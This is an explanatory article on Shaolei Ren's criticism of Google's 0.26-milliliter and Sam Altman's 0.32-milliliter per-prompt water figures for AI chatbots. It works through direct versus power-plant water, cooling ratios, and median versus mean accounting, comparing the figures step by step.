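# Shaolei Ren's criticism of Google's and Sam Altman's per-prompt water figures

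## How the three per-prompt water figures were calculated

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the average ChatGPT query consumes about 0.32 milliliters of water. In August Google gave a figure of 0.26 milliliters for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant. "Query" and "prompt" both mean one request to a chatbot together with its answer. Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, had earlier estimated 10 to 50 milliliters for GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and Google cited that estimate to show how small its own figure was. Ren objected that Google had left out the water that power plants consume to make the electricity, and that it was comparing figures calculated by different methods.

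Since about 2013, Ren has studied the water use of data centers, the warehouses of servers behind online services. *The Unquenchable Thirst of AI*, Danelski's profile for Ren's university, traces the idea to Miami in 2012, where Ren noticed lawn sprinklers running in the rain. Other computer scientists had already written about using computers to save water, so Ren looked at the water that computers need.

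The GPT-3 estimate first appeared in April 2023 in a preprint by Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, with Ren as corresponding author. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, formally published it as *Making AI Less 'Thirsty'* (2025) in its July 2025 issue. Altman gave his figure in a blog post on June 10, 2025, and Google's paper followed on August 21.

### Where the water goes

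Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and many data centers use cooling towers to remove it from the building. Li and colleagues describe a typical design with two loops of water. A sealed loop runs between the server room and a chiller and loses no water. An open loop runs between the chiller and the tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. Evaporation leaves salts and minerals behind, so after three to ten rounds the operator has to drain the remaining water and replenish the loop with clean water, in many cases drinking water.

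Power plants also evaporate water, on a larger scale. A coal, gas or nuclear plant boils water to spin a turbine and then condenses the steam with cooler water from a river or lake, some of which evaporates. Estimates of this water use usually include hydroelectric dams, because holding a river back in a reservoir increases evaporation.

So a prompt can consume water in two places. Direct water evaporates at the data center itself, mainly for cooling. Indirect water is what power plants consume to generate the data center's electricity. (Much of the literature says "scope 1" and "scope 2", terms from carbon accounting. Scope 3 is the water for making the chips and servers. Ren leaves it out for lack of public data, and Google's water figure doesn't cover it either.)

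A data center can consume water indirectly without consuming any directly. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the footprint of language models beyond their initial training, counts zero direct water use because the data center had sealed cooling with no evaporation. It estimates that the work still consumed 15.9 million liters, all at power plants.

Whether a figure measures withdrawal or consumption also matters. Withdrawal is all the water a facility takes in, and consumption is the part it doesn't return. The two are fairly close for a cooling tower, where about 80% of the intake evaporates. For power plants, Li and colleagues put average US withdrawal at 43.8 liters per kilowatt-hour of electricity and average consumption at 3.1, a 14-fold difference. Ren's and Google's per-prompt figures both measure consumption.

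Getting from electricity to water takes three ratios:

- **Water usage effectiveness (WUE)** is liters of direct water per kilowatt-hour that the computing equipment uses. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) takes the definition from an international standard, ISO/IEC 30134-9. Despite the name, lower is better. Li and colleagues give about 1 for Google's worldwide average and 9 for a large commercial data center in an Arizona summer.
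- **Power usage effectiveness (PUE)** is a data center's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.1 means that cooling, power conversion and other overhead add 10%.
- **The water intensity of electricity** is liters of water consumed at power plants per kilowatt-hour generated. For a given region it is an average over the fuels in use there, weighted by how much electricity each one supplies.

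One liter per kilowatt-hour equals one milliliter per watt-hour (Wh), a more convenient unit for the small amounts a prompt uses.

### Ren's estimate for GPT-3

Ren's formula adds the two kinds of water:

water = server energy × WUE + server energy × PUE × water intensity of electricity

PUE applies only to indirect water use, because the power plant has to supply the whole building, including the chillers. WUE already divides all the cooling water by the energy used by the computing equipment, so multiplying direct water use by PUE would count the overhead twice.

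For the US average, Li and colleagues use 4 Wh of server energy per request, a WUE of 0.55, a PUE of 1.17 and a water intensity of 3.142 liters per kilowatt-hour. The direct part, used at the data center, is 4 × 0.55, or 2.2 milliliters. The indirect part, used to generate the electricity, is 4 × 1.17 × 3.142, or 14.7 milliliters. The total is 16.9 milliliters, about 87% of it indirect, so a half-liter bottle covers about 30 requests.

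The WUE and PUE are Microsoft's annual averages. The team chose GPT-3 because OpenAI trained and ran it in Microsoft's data centers, and Microsoft publishes both ratios by location. The water intensity comes from the World Resources Institute, a research organization, and is on the low side. A 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory puts the US figure at 4.35, which would raise the total from 16.9 to about 22.6 milliliters.

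The energy figure is much less certain. It comes from a remark in OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 that generating 100 pages of text takes on the order of 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or 4 Wh a page. OpenAI gave no details. Li and colleagues suspect that this covers only the graphics chips while they generate text, and they assume 4 Wh for the whole server on a medium-sized request, with up to about 800 words in and 150 to 300 words out. They consider this conservative, citing tests on newer Nvidia servers in which a request took about 10 Wh with Llama-3-70B, a model less than half the size of GPT-3, and about 16 Wh with Falcon-180B, which is about the same size as GPT-3.

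The water estimate is proportional to the energy used per request. At 16 Wh, the US average would be 68 milliliters per request, and at 0.4 Wh it would be 1.7 milliliters. An error in Microsoft's WUE would matter much less, because direct water is a small part of the total.

It would be natural to read "10 to 50 milliliters" as an error bar around that uncertainty. It isn't one. Li and colleagues put the same 4 Wh through the ratios for 17 places where Microsoft had data centers or was building them, and the range comes from the differences between those places. A selection:

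| Location | WUE (L/kWh) | PUE | Water intensity (L/kWh) | Direct water (ml) | Indirect water (ml) | Total (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State | 0.95 | 1.15 | 9.501 | 3.8 | 43.7 | 47.5 |
| Arizona | 1.63 | 1.18 | 4.959 | 6.5 | 23.4 | 29.9 |
| India (planned) | 0 | 1.43 | 3.445 | 0 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Indonesia (planned) | 1.90 | 1.32 | 2.271 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 19.6 |
| US average | 0.55 | 1.17 | 3.142 | 2.2 | 14.7 | 16.9 |
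| Texas | 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.287 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Ireland | 0.02 | 1.19 | 1.476 | 0.1 | 7.0 | 7.1 |

Washington has the highest figure because it runs largely on hydropower, and reservoirs lose a lot of water to evaporation. India and Indonesia have almost equal figures, although Microsoft projected no direct water use for its Indian site and the highest WUE in the set for its Indonesian one.

The range doesn't quite fit the table, either. Texas and Ireland are both below 10 milliliters, and in Ireland a half-liter bottle would last for 70 requests, more than the 50 in the article's summary. The error is small, and correcting it would lower the bottom of the range by about 3 milliliters. The wording has also changed over time. *AI programs consume large volumes of scarce water* (Danelski, 2023), the university's press release for the preprint, gave 20 to 50 queries per half liter.

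### Altman's figure

Altman gives his figure in a parenthetical remark in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay about the approach of superintelligence, after arguing that the cost of intelligence should eventually fall to near the cost of electricity. He writes that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh and "about 0.000085 gallons of water; roughly one fifteenth of a teaspoon". A US gallon is 3,785 milliliters, so that is 0.32 milliliters.

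Altman gave no method for his water figure. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed the disclosure as better than nothing but listed missing details, including what an "average query" is and whether the water is direct or indirect. Two months later, Google researchers Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the same complaint in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, writing that without a stated method the number was "impossible to compare with other estimates".

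Altman has since given a different per-prompt figure. On a podcast in late summer 2026 he said, from memory, that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one California almond. Tom's Guide's *Should you feel guilty using ChatGPT?* used a common estimate of 1.1 gallons per almond to calculate about 0.11 milliliters per query, a third of the 2025 figure. ChatGPT's cooling may have improved that much, or the almond may have been a loose comparison, but outsiders can't tell which. When CalMatters' *Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?* (2026) asked Ren about it, Ren said "the information we have is so limited".

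### Google's measurement

Elsworth and colleagues at Google identified every model that serves the Gemini app, including the small supporting models that rank, classify and route prompts, and matched each model to the computers that run it. They logged the power those computers drew at their power supplies and multiplied it by the hours of use and the data center's PUE. Then they divided the resulting energy by the number of prompts over the same period, a day or longer.

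Google calculated that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. It finds this median by ranking models, not individual prompts. Accelerators, the specialized chips that do most of the model's computation, used 0.14 Wh, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines that Google keeps ready for surges and breakdowns added 0.02 Wh, and data center overhead added another 0.02 Wh. The total excludes model training, the networks that carry prompts to Google, and the user's device.

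Most of this was unavailable to outside researchers. Earlier estimates usually multiplied a chip's specifications by a guess about the model and its traffic, and the results varied widely. Elsworth and colleagues list one of 3 Wh for a GPT-3.5 prompt, one of 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT prompt, and a calculator that returns between 1.83 and 6.95 Wh for a short answer. Researchers who ran open models on test hardware had real measurements, but their machines might have been handling one request at a time, while a commercial service handles many at once. Two such benchmarks differed sixfold on the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Google knew how busy its chips were, how many sat idle and how many prompts they answered. However, nobody else can repeat its measurement, because the power logs and prompt counts are internal.

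Google also calculated a narrower figure, counting only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of its data centers, which gave 0.10 Wh and 0.12 milliliters for the median prompt. Vahdat and Dean (2025), in *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, the announcement accompanying the paper, say this version "substantially underestimates the real operational footprint of AI", and Google chose the higher of its two energy figures.

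The same paper reports that energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, mostly through better models. That implies the median Gemini prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, twice the 4 Wh Ren assumed for GPT-3. His assumption was therefore plausible for its time, at least by Google's own account. Google was still citing the 33-fold drop on its sustainability site in July 2026.

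To get from energy to water, Elsworth and colleagues use one line:

water = (total energy − overhead energy) × WUE

The WUE is Google's average for the previous calendar year, 1.15 liters per kilowatt-hour, in the variant of the standard that subtracts the water a data center returns. The published figures give (0.24 − 0.02) × 1.15 = 0.253 milliliters, which rounds to 0.25, but Google reported 0.26. Rounding in the energy figures is enough to explain the difference. A total of 0.244 Wh also rounds to 0.24, and dividing it by Google's average PUE of 1.09, then multiplying by 1.15, gives 0.257 milliliters, which rounds to 0.26.

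Total energy minus overhead energy is the energy used by the computing equipment, which Ren calls server energy. Google's formula is therefore the direct-water part of Ren's formula, without the indirect-water part.

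## The objection that Google left out indirect water

On the day Google published its paper, Ren criticized it for leaving out indirect water. "They're just hiding the critical information," he told Justine Calma of The Verge (2025), in *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops of water*, adding that this "really spreads the wrong message to the world". Alex de Vries-Gao, a doctoral researcher at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam who studies the energy use of AI and cryptocurrency mining, agreed with Ren, telling Calma, "You only see the tip of the iceberg, basically."

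Indirect water is usually the larger part of the total. In *The Real Story on AI's Water Use* (2025), published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Ren and Amy Luers write that it often makes up 80 percent or more of a data center's water use. Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici of Harvard estimate that 472 large US data centers account for about 300 billion liters a year, roughly three-quarters of it indirectly, through electricity generation, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026).

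Li and colleagues argue that data centers are accountable for this water, just as they are for the carbon emissions of the power plants that supply them. Some companies accept this. Meta, for example, reported its indirect water use for 2023, which works out to 3.7 liters per kilowatt-hour across its data centers. But companies rarely disclose indirect water use, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), so Google was following common practice.

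### Saving water by using more electricity

An operator can often save water at the data center by using more electricity. It can run chillers and fans that release the heat into the outside air instead of evaporating water. Power plants then consume more water to supply the extra electricity, and a figure that covers only direct water use doesn't count that water.

Estimates of how much electricity water cooling saves differ. Ren and Luers write that water-cooled data centers use about 10 percent less energy than air-cooled ones. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a later study that Ren led, cites company disclosures of 25 to 35 percent savings, especially in summer.

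Alston, Love and Haider (2026), in *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid*, simulated a large data center in Michigan with water-cooled and air-cooled chillers. Switching from the water-cooled chiller to the air-cooled one cut direct water use by 97%, from 6.45 to 0.21 million cubic meters a year. It also raised electricity use by 32%, which increased indirect water use from 4.48 to 5.91 million cubic meters. Total water use fell by 44%, far less than the direct figure alone would suggest.

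Google similarly plans to use air cooling during normal operations at all its new data centers in places with high water stress. Elsworth and colleagues expect WUE there to approach zero as older equipment is retired. Under Google's formula, a prompt answered there would then count as using almost no water, however much the power plants consumed.

Air cooling also reduces total water use unless it raises the data center's electricity use by more than about a third, assuming Google's average WUE of 1.15 and PUE of 1.09 and the US average water intensity of 3.142. The 10 percent difference that Ren and Luers give is well below that threshold. The difference in the company disclosures is close to it, because if a water-cooled data center uses 25 percent less electricity than an air-cooled one, the air-cooled one uses 33 percent more.

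Newer equipment may weaken the trade-off. In *Estimating data center water use*, a review of 31 studies, Masanet (2026) explains that some liquid-cooled AI servers can run with coolant at 45°C or higher. In most climates the outside air is cooler than that nearly all year, so fans can remove the heat without using a chiller or evaporating water.

### How much the omission adds

Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt, multiplied by the US average of 3.142 milliliters per watt-hour from Ren's paper, gives 0.75 milliliters of indirect water. Adding that to Google's 0.26 gives about 1 milliliter, roughly four times the published figure. (The 0.24 Wh already includes the data center's overhead, so there is no need to multiply by PUE.)

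This is a rough estimate, and neither Google's nor Ren's own. The real number depends on which power plants supply the data centers that run Gemini. Keeping Google's direct figure fixed and changing only the water intensity gives this range:

| Water intensity used | L/kWh | Indirect water (ml) | Total (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1.287 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| US average in Ren's paper | 3.142 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
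| Meta's data centers worldwide, 2023 | 3.7 | 0.89 | 1.15 |
| US average, Lawrence Berkeley | 4.35 | 1.04 | 1.30 |
| US power plants supplying data centers, Lawrence Berkeley | 4.52 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| Washington State | 9.501 | 2.28 | 2.54 |

At the US average in Ren's paper, indirect water is about three-quarters of the total. That is slightly less than the 80 percent in IEEE Spectrum, because Google's data centers evaporate about twice as much water per kilowatt-hour as Microsoft's in the GPT-3 estimate.

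### Whether Google hid it

"Hiding" is too strong a word, because Elsworth and colleagues define their metric near the start of their paper as "the water consumed for cooling machines and associated infrastructure in data centers", which clearly leaves out water used by power plants. They also publish the energy figure needed to estimate that water.

But the paper has a list of exclusions too, and power-plant water isn't on it. Google does count the carbon that power plants emit to supply electricity for each prompt. A reader who noticed that, and who saw Google call its method "comprehensive", could easily assume the water figure covered power plants as well. Google should have listed the omission, especially since it proposes its method as a standard for others.

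Andy Masley thinks Google did enough. Masley heads an organization in Washington, D.C. in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and writes about AI and the environment on Substack. Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, argues that reporting only direct water isn't deceptive as long as the company makes clear that it is doing so. (He does fault Google for comparing its figure with Ren's, which includes both kinds.)

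Masley's main complaint is that Calma's article in The Verge says Google left out most of the water but never estimates how much. The only larger number in the article is the 50 milliliters from Ren's earlier research, so a reader might guess that the true figure is close to that. Using Lawrence Berkeley's figure of 4.52 liters per kilowatt-hour, Masley calculates 1.62 milliliters, or about 32 drops instead of five. He estimates that this is a millionth of the water that an average American's way of life consumes in a day. His total is slightly high because he rounds Google's energy figure from 0.24 Wh up to 0.3 Wh. Without the rounding, it would be 1.34 milliliters.

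At least one news outlet made the mistake that Masley worried about. ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI*, which draws on Calma's reporting, attributes to Ren the claim that a Gemini prompt uses 50 milliliters of water when indirect use is included. That figure was the top of Ren's range for GPT-3, and he doesn't apply it to Gemini anywhere in Calma's article.

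Masley is right that the article needed a number, but the omission still matters. Although a milliliter is very little water, a published measurement that is too low by a factor of four is a poor guide to the total.

Google declined to answer Calma's other questions on the record. In a later statement, which ITdaily added to its article, the company called the UC Riverside research "flawed" and argued that general assumptions are fine for high-level estimates but "obscure precise benchmarking". In the parts ITdaily quotes, Google doesn't explain why it left out indirect water.

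### Whether power-plant water belongs in the figure

Some experts would leave out indirect water. Jonathan Koomey, a computing researcher who co-authored Lawrence Berkeley work on AI and water, told WIRED (2025) that he increasingly doubts that off-site water belongs in a data center's footprint, because people don't usually count it for other industries.

This is a good argument about comparisons. It is unfair to compare a data center with a golf course and count power-plant water only for the data center, because nearly everything that runs on electricity consumes water at power plants. In 2023, US data centers accounted for about 4.6% of the power sector's water consumption, compared with 35.4% for the commercial sector as a whole, according to *There are many ways to minimise water use related to AI operations*, an article on the OECD's AI website.

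That argument is weaker as a reason never to count indirect water. People do count it for some products. The same WIRED article puts a burger at more than 400 gallons, which must include water used outside the restaurant. An operator choosing between water and air cooling also needs to know both direct and indirect water use to tell whether it is saving any. Koomey told WIRED that people have to look at the design of each proposed data center and can't assume its water use is harmless.

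A more technical dispute is whether to count evaporation from hydroelectric dams. In a later post, *I might have found the specific way*, Masley estimates that about half of the water consumption attributed to US electricity is evaporation from dammed lakes and rivers. Most of those dams would probably exist without data centers, so the water would evaporate anyway. Washington State gets about 65% of its electricity from hydropower, and excluding this evaporation lowers Ren's estimate for a GPT-3 request there from 47.5 to about 5.5 milliliters.

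Researchers have not settled on how to count the water that evaporates from hydropower reservoirs. Masanet gives a US example in which the water intensity of hydropower is either 84 or 4.32 liters per kilowatt-hour, depending on the method. The higher figure assigns all the evaporation to electricity. The lower one first subtracts the water that would have evaporated from the same land and river without the dam, then divides the remainder equally among electricity and the reservoir's other uses, such as irrigation, flood control and recreation. Masley's numbers for Washington imply that Ren's source used about 14 liters per kilowatt-hour. Masanet doesn't endorse either method but asks researchers to state which one they used.

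Assigning some of the reservoir evaporation to hydropower makes sense when dividing up all the water that the electricity system consumes, since many dams exist at least partly to generate electricity. But a reservoir loses the same amount whether or not someone sends one more prompt, so it makes more sense to leave evaporation out when estimating how much water that prompt consumes. Alston and colleagues leave it out and count hydropower's water consumption as zero.

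But even if hydropower's water use is set to zero, an extra prompt still uses indirect water, including where dams supply much of the electricity. In the Michigan model, hydroelectric and nuclear plants already run near full capacity, and natural gas plants adjust their output to follow demand. That model's indirect water use is about 1.45 liters per kilowatt-hour, at which rate a Gemini prompt would use about 0.61 milliliters in total. Taking Masley's half off the US average in Ren's paper gives 0.64 milliliters. Both totals exclude reservoirs and are still more than double Google's figure.

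There is also a case for counting the two kinds of water separately. Guidi and Dominici treat them as separate problems because cooling strains the water supply near the data center, while electricity generation affects a wider region. Data centers often take drinking water from the same pipes as homes, while power plants mostly use water that isn't fit to drink. For that reason, *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Ren's own later study, leaves out indirect water when examining the effect of data centers on public water systems. Ren and Luers point out that power plants can still strain rivers, aquifers and ecosystems, especially in dry regions.

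Alston and colleagues also modeled three data centers that developers have proposed in southeast Michigan. Direct water use was 57% of the total, all of it from two river basins near the sites. Power plants around the state consumed the other 43%. In one basin with no data center, the share of the available water that people consume rose by about 1.5 percentage points, entirely because of power plants. Readers couldn't learn this from Google's 0.26 milliliters or from a combined total of 1 milliliter. With two separate figures, they could at least see how much of the water comes from the data center's own surroundings, and Ren's paper on GPT-3 gives both.

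### The same objection about carbon

Ren and de Vries-Gao had a similar complaint about Google's carbon figure. Google reported only market-based emissions, which credit a company for the clean energy it buys, and left out location-based emissions, which reflect the mix of power plants on the grids where its data centers operate. Ren told Calma that the location-based figure is "the groundtruth." Both said Google should have included it, in line with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an international standard for reporting emissions.

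For carbon, Google did publish the figures readers need to calculate the missing location-based total. Elsworth and colleagues give 2024 emissions of 94 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour by the market-based method and 345 by the location-based method. The electricity for a 0.24 Wh prompt therefore accounts for 0.023 or 0.083 grams. Google adds another 0.010 grams, mostly for manufacturing the hardware, so switching to the location-based method raises the total from about 0.03 to about 0.09 grams.

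The choice of method also affects how much progress Google can report. Google says emissions per prompt fell 44-fold in a year, partly because it bought more clean energy. With its location-based figures, the drop would be about 35-fold, nearly all of it from using less electricity per prompt.

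## The objection that the figures cannot be compared

In Google's paper, Elsworth and colleagues write that 0.26 milliliters is "orders of magnitude less than previous estimates" of 45 to 50 milliliters. The higher figure is the top of Ren's range for GPT-3, and the lower comes from the French company Mistral AI. Ren told Calma that the comparison with his number was misleading, because his estimate covers direct and indirect water and Google's covers only direct water. He and de Vries-Gao also objected that earlier work used averages, while Google used a median.

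Google's researchers attribute much of the disagreement between published energy estimates to the measurement boundary, meaning the list of activities that a figure counts. But they give three other reasons, all about energy, why their own results are so much lower than earlier ones: Google measured a real service, its models are more efficient than the open models that outsiders test, and it processes many prompts at once. They never mention that the 50-milliliter figure includes water used by power plants and the 0.26-milliliter figure doesn't.

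### From 50 milliliters to 0.26

Li and colleagues had already published the numbers for a fairer comparison. Their 50 is a rounded version of the estimate for Washington State, and it is possible to get from there to Google's number in steps:

| Estimate | Water per prompt (ml) | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 in Washington State, direct and indirect | 47.5 | |
| GPT-3, US average, direct and indirect | 16.9 | 2.8-fold |
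| GPT-3, US average, direct only | 2.2 | 7.7-fold |
| Gemini, Google's average, direct only | 0.26 | 8.5-fold |

The figures differ by a factor of about 183. Using the US average instead of Washington and leaving out indirect water account for a factor of about 22, and neither change has anything to do with Gemini. Only the remaining 8.5-fold drop reflects a newer model, newer hardware and different cooling. Google was right that its figure is far lower, but the like-for-like difference is about one order of magnitude, not the two or more that "orders of magnitude" suggests.

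The size of each factor depends on the order of the steps. Dropping indirect water from the Washington estimate first reduces it from 47.5 to 3.8 milliliters, a factor of 12.5, compared with 7.7 in the table. Moving to the US average then reduces it by a factor of only 1.7. The product of the factors is the same in either order, but there is no single correct figure for how much of the gap comes from indirect water.

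Counting both direct and indirect water, and assuming US-average electricity, a GPT-3 request used 16.9 milliliters and a Gemini prompt uses about 1 milliliter. That 17-fold drop is twice as large as the drop in direct water alone. Direct water fell less because Google's data centers evaporate roughly twice as much water per kilowatt-hour as Microsoft's, which offset part of the roughly 18-fold drop in server energy, from 4 Wh to 0.22 Wh. Google would therefore have shown a larger improvement since GPT-3 if it had counted indirect water for both models.

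At 8 of the 17 locations, Ren's estimate of direct water for a GPT-3 request is lower than Google's 0.26 milliliters for Gemini. It is 0.08 milliliters in Ireland and 0.24 in the Netherlands, because Microsoft's data centers there evaporate very little water. The data centers at the other six of these locations were still under construction, so their numbers are based on Microsoft's projections. Climate and the cooling system can easily affect direct water use more than the AI model does, so these lower figures don't show that GPT-3 was more efficient than Gemini.

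The 33-fold drop in energy per Gemini prompt also makes Ren's range look less extreme. Google used the same WUE for 2023 and 2024, so the median prompt in May 2024 would have used about 8.6 milliliters of direct water, or about 33 milliliters including indirect water at the US average. The second figure is well inside Ren's range of 10 to 50 milliliters. Most of the difference Google advertised seems to have arisen within its own service in a single year.

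### What Mistral counted

A month before Google's paper, Mistral AI reported in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (July 2025) that a 400-token response from Le Chat consumes 45 milliliters of water. Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, and 400 of them make roughly 300 English words.

The number comes from a life-cycle analysis, which tries to count a product's effects from manufacturing onward. Mistral did the analysis with the consultancy Carbone 4 and with ADEME, the French government's ecological transition agency. Two other consultancies reviewed it. The analysis covers the electricity for processors and cooling. It also covers server manufacturing, which Ren and Google both leave out of their water figures. It excludes the user's device, and Mistral reports training separately.

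Mistral calls the study "a first approximation". Nobody has yet compiled a reliable inventory of what goes into making the graphics chips, so the company had to estimate the impact of manufacturing them, which accounts for "a significant portion of total impacts". Mistral also doesn't divide the 45 milliliters between cooling, electricity and hardware, so the figure can't be broken down as Ren's estimate can.

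The carbon figures offer a rough check on why the water figures differ. Mistral reports 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per response, and Google's figure is about 0.09 grams. Both use the location-based method and include hardware. The carbon gap is therefore about 12-fold, compared with 173-fold for water. If Le Chat just used more electricity and hardware per response, the two gaps should be more alike. Much of the water gap therefore probably comes from what each company counted. This is far from proof, because the companies use different power grids, and cleaner electricity at Mistral would shrink the carbon gap.

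### Median and average

Google's energy figure for the "median prompt" is actually the mean for one model. Elsworth and colleagues calculate the mean energy per prompt for each model that serves the Gemini app and rank the models by that number. Then they count prompts up the ranking to the 50th percentile, and the mean for the model that serves that prompt becomes the "median" for the day. They apply the WUE to this energy figure to get the water figure.

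Here is an invented example with three models:

| Invented model | Share of prompts | Mean energy per prompt (Wh) | Share of total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 0.24 | 10% |
| Medium | 30% | 1 | 21% |
| Large | 10% | 10 | 69% |

Suppose 60% of prompts go to a small model that uses 0.24 Wh per prompt, while 30% use 1 Wh each and 10% use 10 Wh each. The median is then 0.24 Wh, but the mean is about 1.44 Wh, six times as much.

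Suppose people send a billion of these prompts. They use 1,444 megawatt-hours, but someone who multiplied the median by a billion would get 240. The same mistake would make the water total six times too low. The total is the mean times the number of prompts, and nobody can calculate it from the median without knowing the rest of the distribution. Google hasn't published the mean, so nobody outside the company knows how large this error would be for Gemini.

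The median can also stay the same while total use rises sharply. If the large model in the example went from 10 Wh per prompt to 100, the mean would rise to about 10.4 Wh and the median would still be 0.24. The median can also jump when no model has changed. If the small model's share fell from 60% to 49% and the medium model took the difference, the median would go from 0.24 Wh to 1 Wh. Some of the 33-fold improvement could therefore come from a smaller model taking over the median prompt. Google attributes a factor of 23 to "model improvements", and its list of efficiency measures includes smaller models trained from larger ones.

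Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts use far more energy than the rest. Some are very long, and others go to models that run on mostly idle machines. These outliers vary a lot over time and would make a mean fluctuate. That is a good reason to use the median for estimating what an ordinary prompt uses, which is what most people who worry about their own chatbot use want to know. However, the method only protects against outliers on other models, because a very long prompt sent to the model in the middle of the ranking still raises that model's mean.

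For most other purposes, the mean is more useful than the median. A town deciding whether to supply a data center needs to account for all the prompts, including those that use the most water, and so does anyone estimating how much water AI will need in 2030. If more users move to models that reason at length before they answer, water use could grow for quite a while without noticeably changing the median.

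Ren's objection about averages is weaker for his own estimate. Li and colleagues used average ratios for Microsoft's data centers, but their 4 Wh is an assumption about one medium-sized request, not a mean over real requests. That makes it arguably more like Google's median than like a mean that includes the outliers.

Ren made a stronger point to Calma when he faulted Google for not publishing word or token counts. He and Mistral both specify the length of the text in their estimates. If the median Gemini prompt is a one-line question with a two-line answer, then part of the 8.5-fold drop since GPT-3 comes from shorter text rather than greater efficiency. Google very likely has these counts, since it names high token counts in its paper as one cause of the outliers. It could easily have settled the question by publishing the typical length.

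### Altman's figure

Google's researchers said that Altman's figure of 0.32 milliliters per query could not be compared with Google's 0.26 because Altman never explained what his number covers. The similarity of the two figures therefore doesn't confirm either one.

The only clue to what Altman's water figure covers is its ratio to his energy figure, about 0.95 milliliters per watt-hour. That is in the normal range for direct water. Google's average is 1.15, and Microsoft's US average in Ren's paper is 0.55. It is too low for direct and indirect water together at any of Ren's 17 locations. The lowest total is Ireland's, at about 1.8, and the US average is 4.2.

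So Altman's figure probably covers only cooling at the data center. But it could also include the water used to generate electricity, if the data center ran mostly on wind and solar power. If the figure does cover only cooling, adding this indirect water at the US average brings it to about 1.4 milliliters, compared with about 1 for Google's.

Altman's energy figure of 0.34 Wh is also hard to compare with Google's 0.24 Wh, because outsiders cannot tell whether it covers everything in the data center, as Google's does, or only the accelerators. If it covers only the accelerators, it needs to be scaled up. Google found that it had to multiply its accelerators' energy by 1.72 to include the other processors, idle machines and overhead, and the same factor would raise Altman's figure to about 0.58 Wh.

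"Average" is ambiguous as well. If Altman meant the mean, his figure, unlike Google's, can be multiplied to estimate total use, and a billion queries would use about 320,000 liters. But he didn't specify whether the queries include requests for images. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* that Altman published the figure before OpenAI released GPT-5.

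Ren doesn't appear to have commented publicly on Altman's 2025 figure by itself. He did discuss company figures in general at a science writers' conference in Chicago on November 9, 2025. The Council for the Advancement of Science Writing hosted the briefing and covered it in *Uncovering the tangled story behind AI's water use*. "All of the numbers can be correct within their own context," Ren said, but he called direct comparisons without that context "not really meaningful". Asked what AI's true water footprint is, even for one query, he answered, "we don't know".

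This position is milder and more defensible than his accusation in August that Google was hiding information. It also leaves room for comparisons that supply the context. Ren and Google both published their formulas and most of their inputs, so readers can compare their figures and find an 8.5-fold or 17-fold drop, but they can't do this with Altman's figure.

### Altman's later statements

In February 2026, while in India for an AI summit, Altman went further and dismissed the issue. "Water is totally fake; it used to be true," he said, as quoted in Business Today's *It takes a lot of energy to train a human too* (2026). He said OpenAI used to rely on evaporative cooling but no longer does, and he mocked the claim that a query uses 17 gallons.

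Altman was right to reject the figure of 17 gallons, but that is about 64 liters, more than a thousand times the top of Ren's range, so rebutting it doesn't rebut Ren's estimate. Altman's statement about cooling is harder to reconcile with his own number from eight months earlier, since 0.95 milliliters per watt-hour suggests a data center that evaporates plenty of water. OpenAI may have changed its cooling since then, but Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a report by Xylem, a water technology company, and the research firm Global Water Intelligence, which found that 56% of data centers worldwide still use evaporative cooling in some form.

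Even if OpenAI has stopped evaporating water altogether, that would eliminate only its direct water use. At 0.34 Wh per query and the US average for power plants, each query would still use about 1.1 milliliters indirectly. This is a tiny amount, but more than three times the figure Altman published in 2025.

Altman's later almond comparison covers 38,000 queries and implies 0.11 milliliters per query. He described it as "total true water accounting, not just what's running in one data center", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water*.

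If Altman meant that the 0.11 milliliters includes water used by power plants, he was making a big claim. At the US average water intensity, that is enough water to generate only 0.035 Wh of electricity, a tenth of the figure he gave in 2025, with none left for cooling the data center. Altman didn't mention a tenfold improvement, though one in 15 months isn't absurd, given that Google reported a 33-fold improvement in 12.

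A simpler explanation, which may well be right, is that Altman was remembering a comparison someone made by dividing a larger estimate for the almond by his 2025 figure for a query. Tom's Guide mentions such an estimate, about 12 liters, which includes rainfall and an allowance for pollution. Dividing 12 liters by 38,000 gives 0.32 milliliters, exactly Altman's 2025 figure. If the comparison was made this way, it adds no new information about ChatGPT. The "total accounting" would then apply only to the almond, because the query's figure leaves out the water used by power plants.

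When CalMatters asked Ren about the almond, he objected to reducing the subject to one statistic. Altman had not specified any of the factors that Ren said affect water use: the data center's location, the outdoor temperature, the type of cooling, the length of the prompt, the amount of reasoning and the output.

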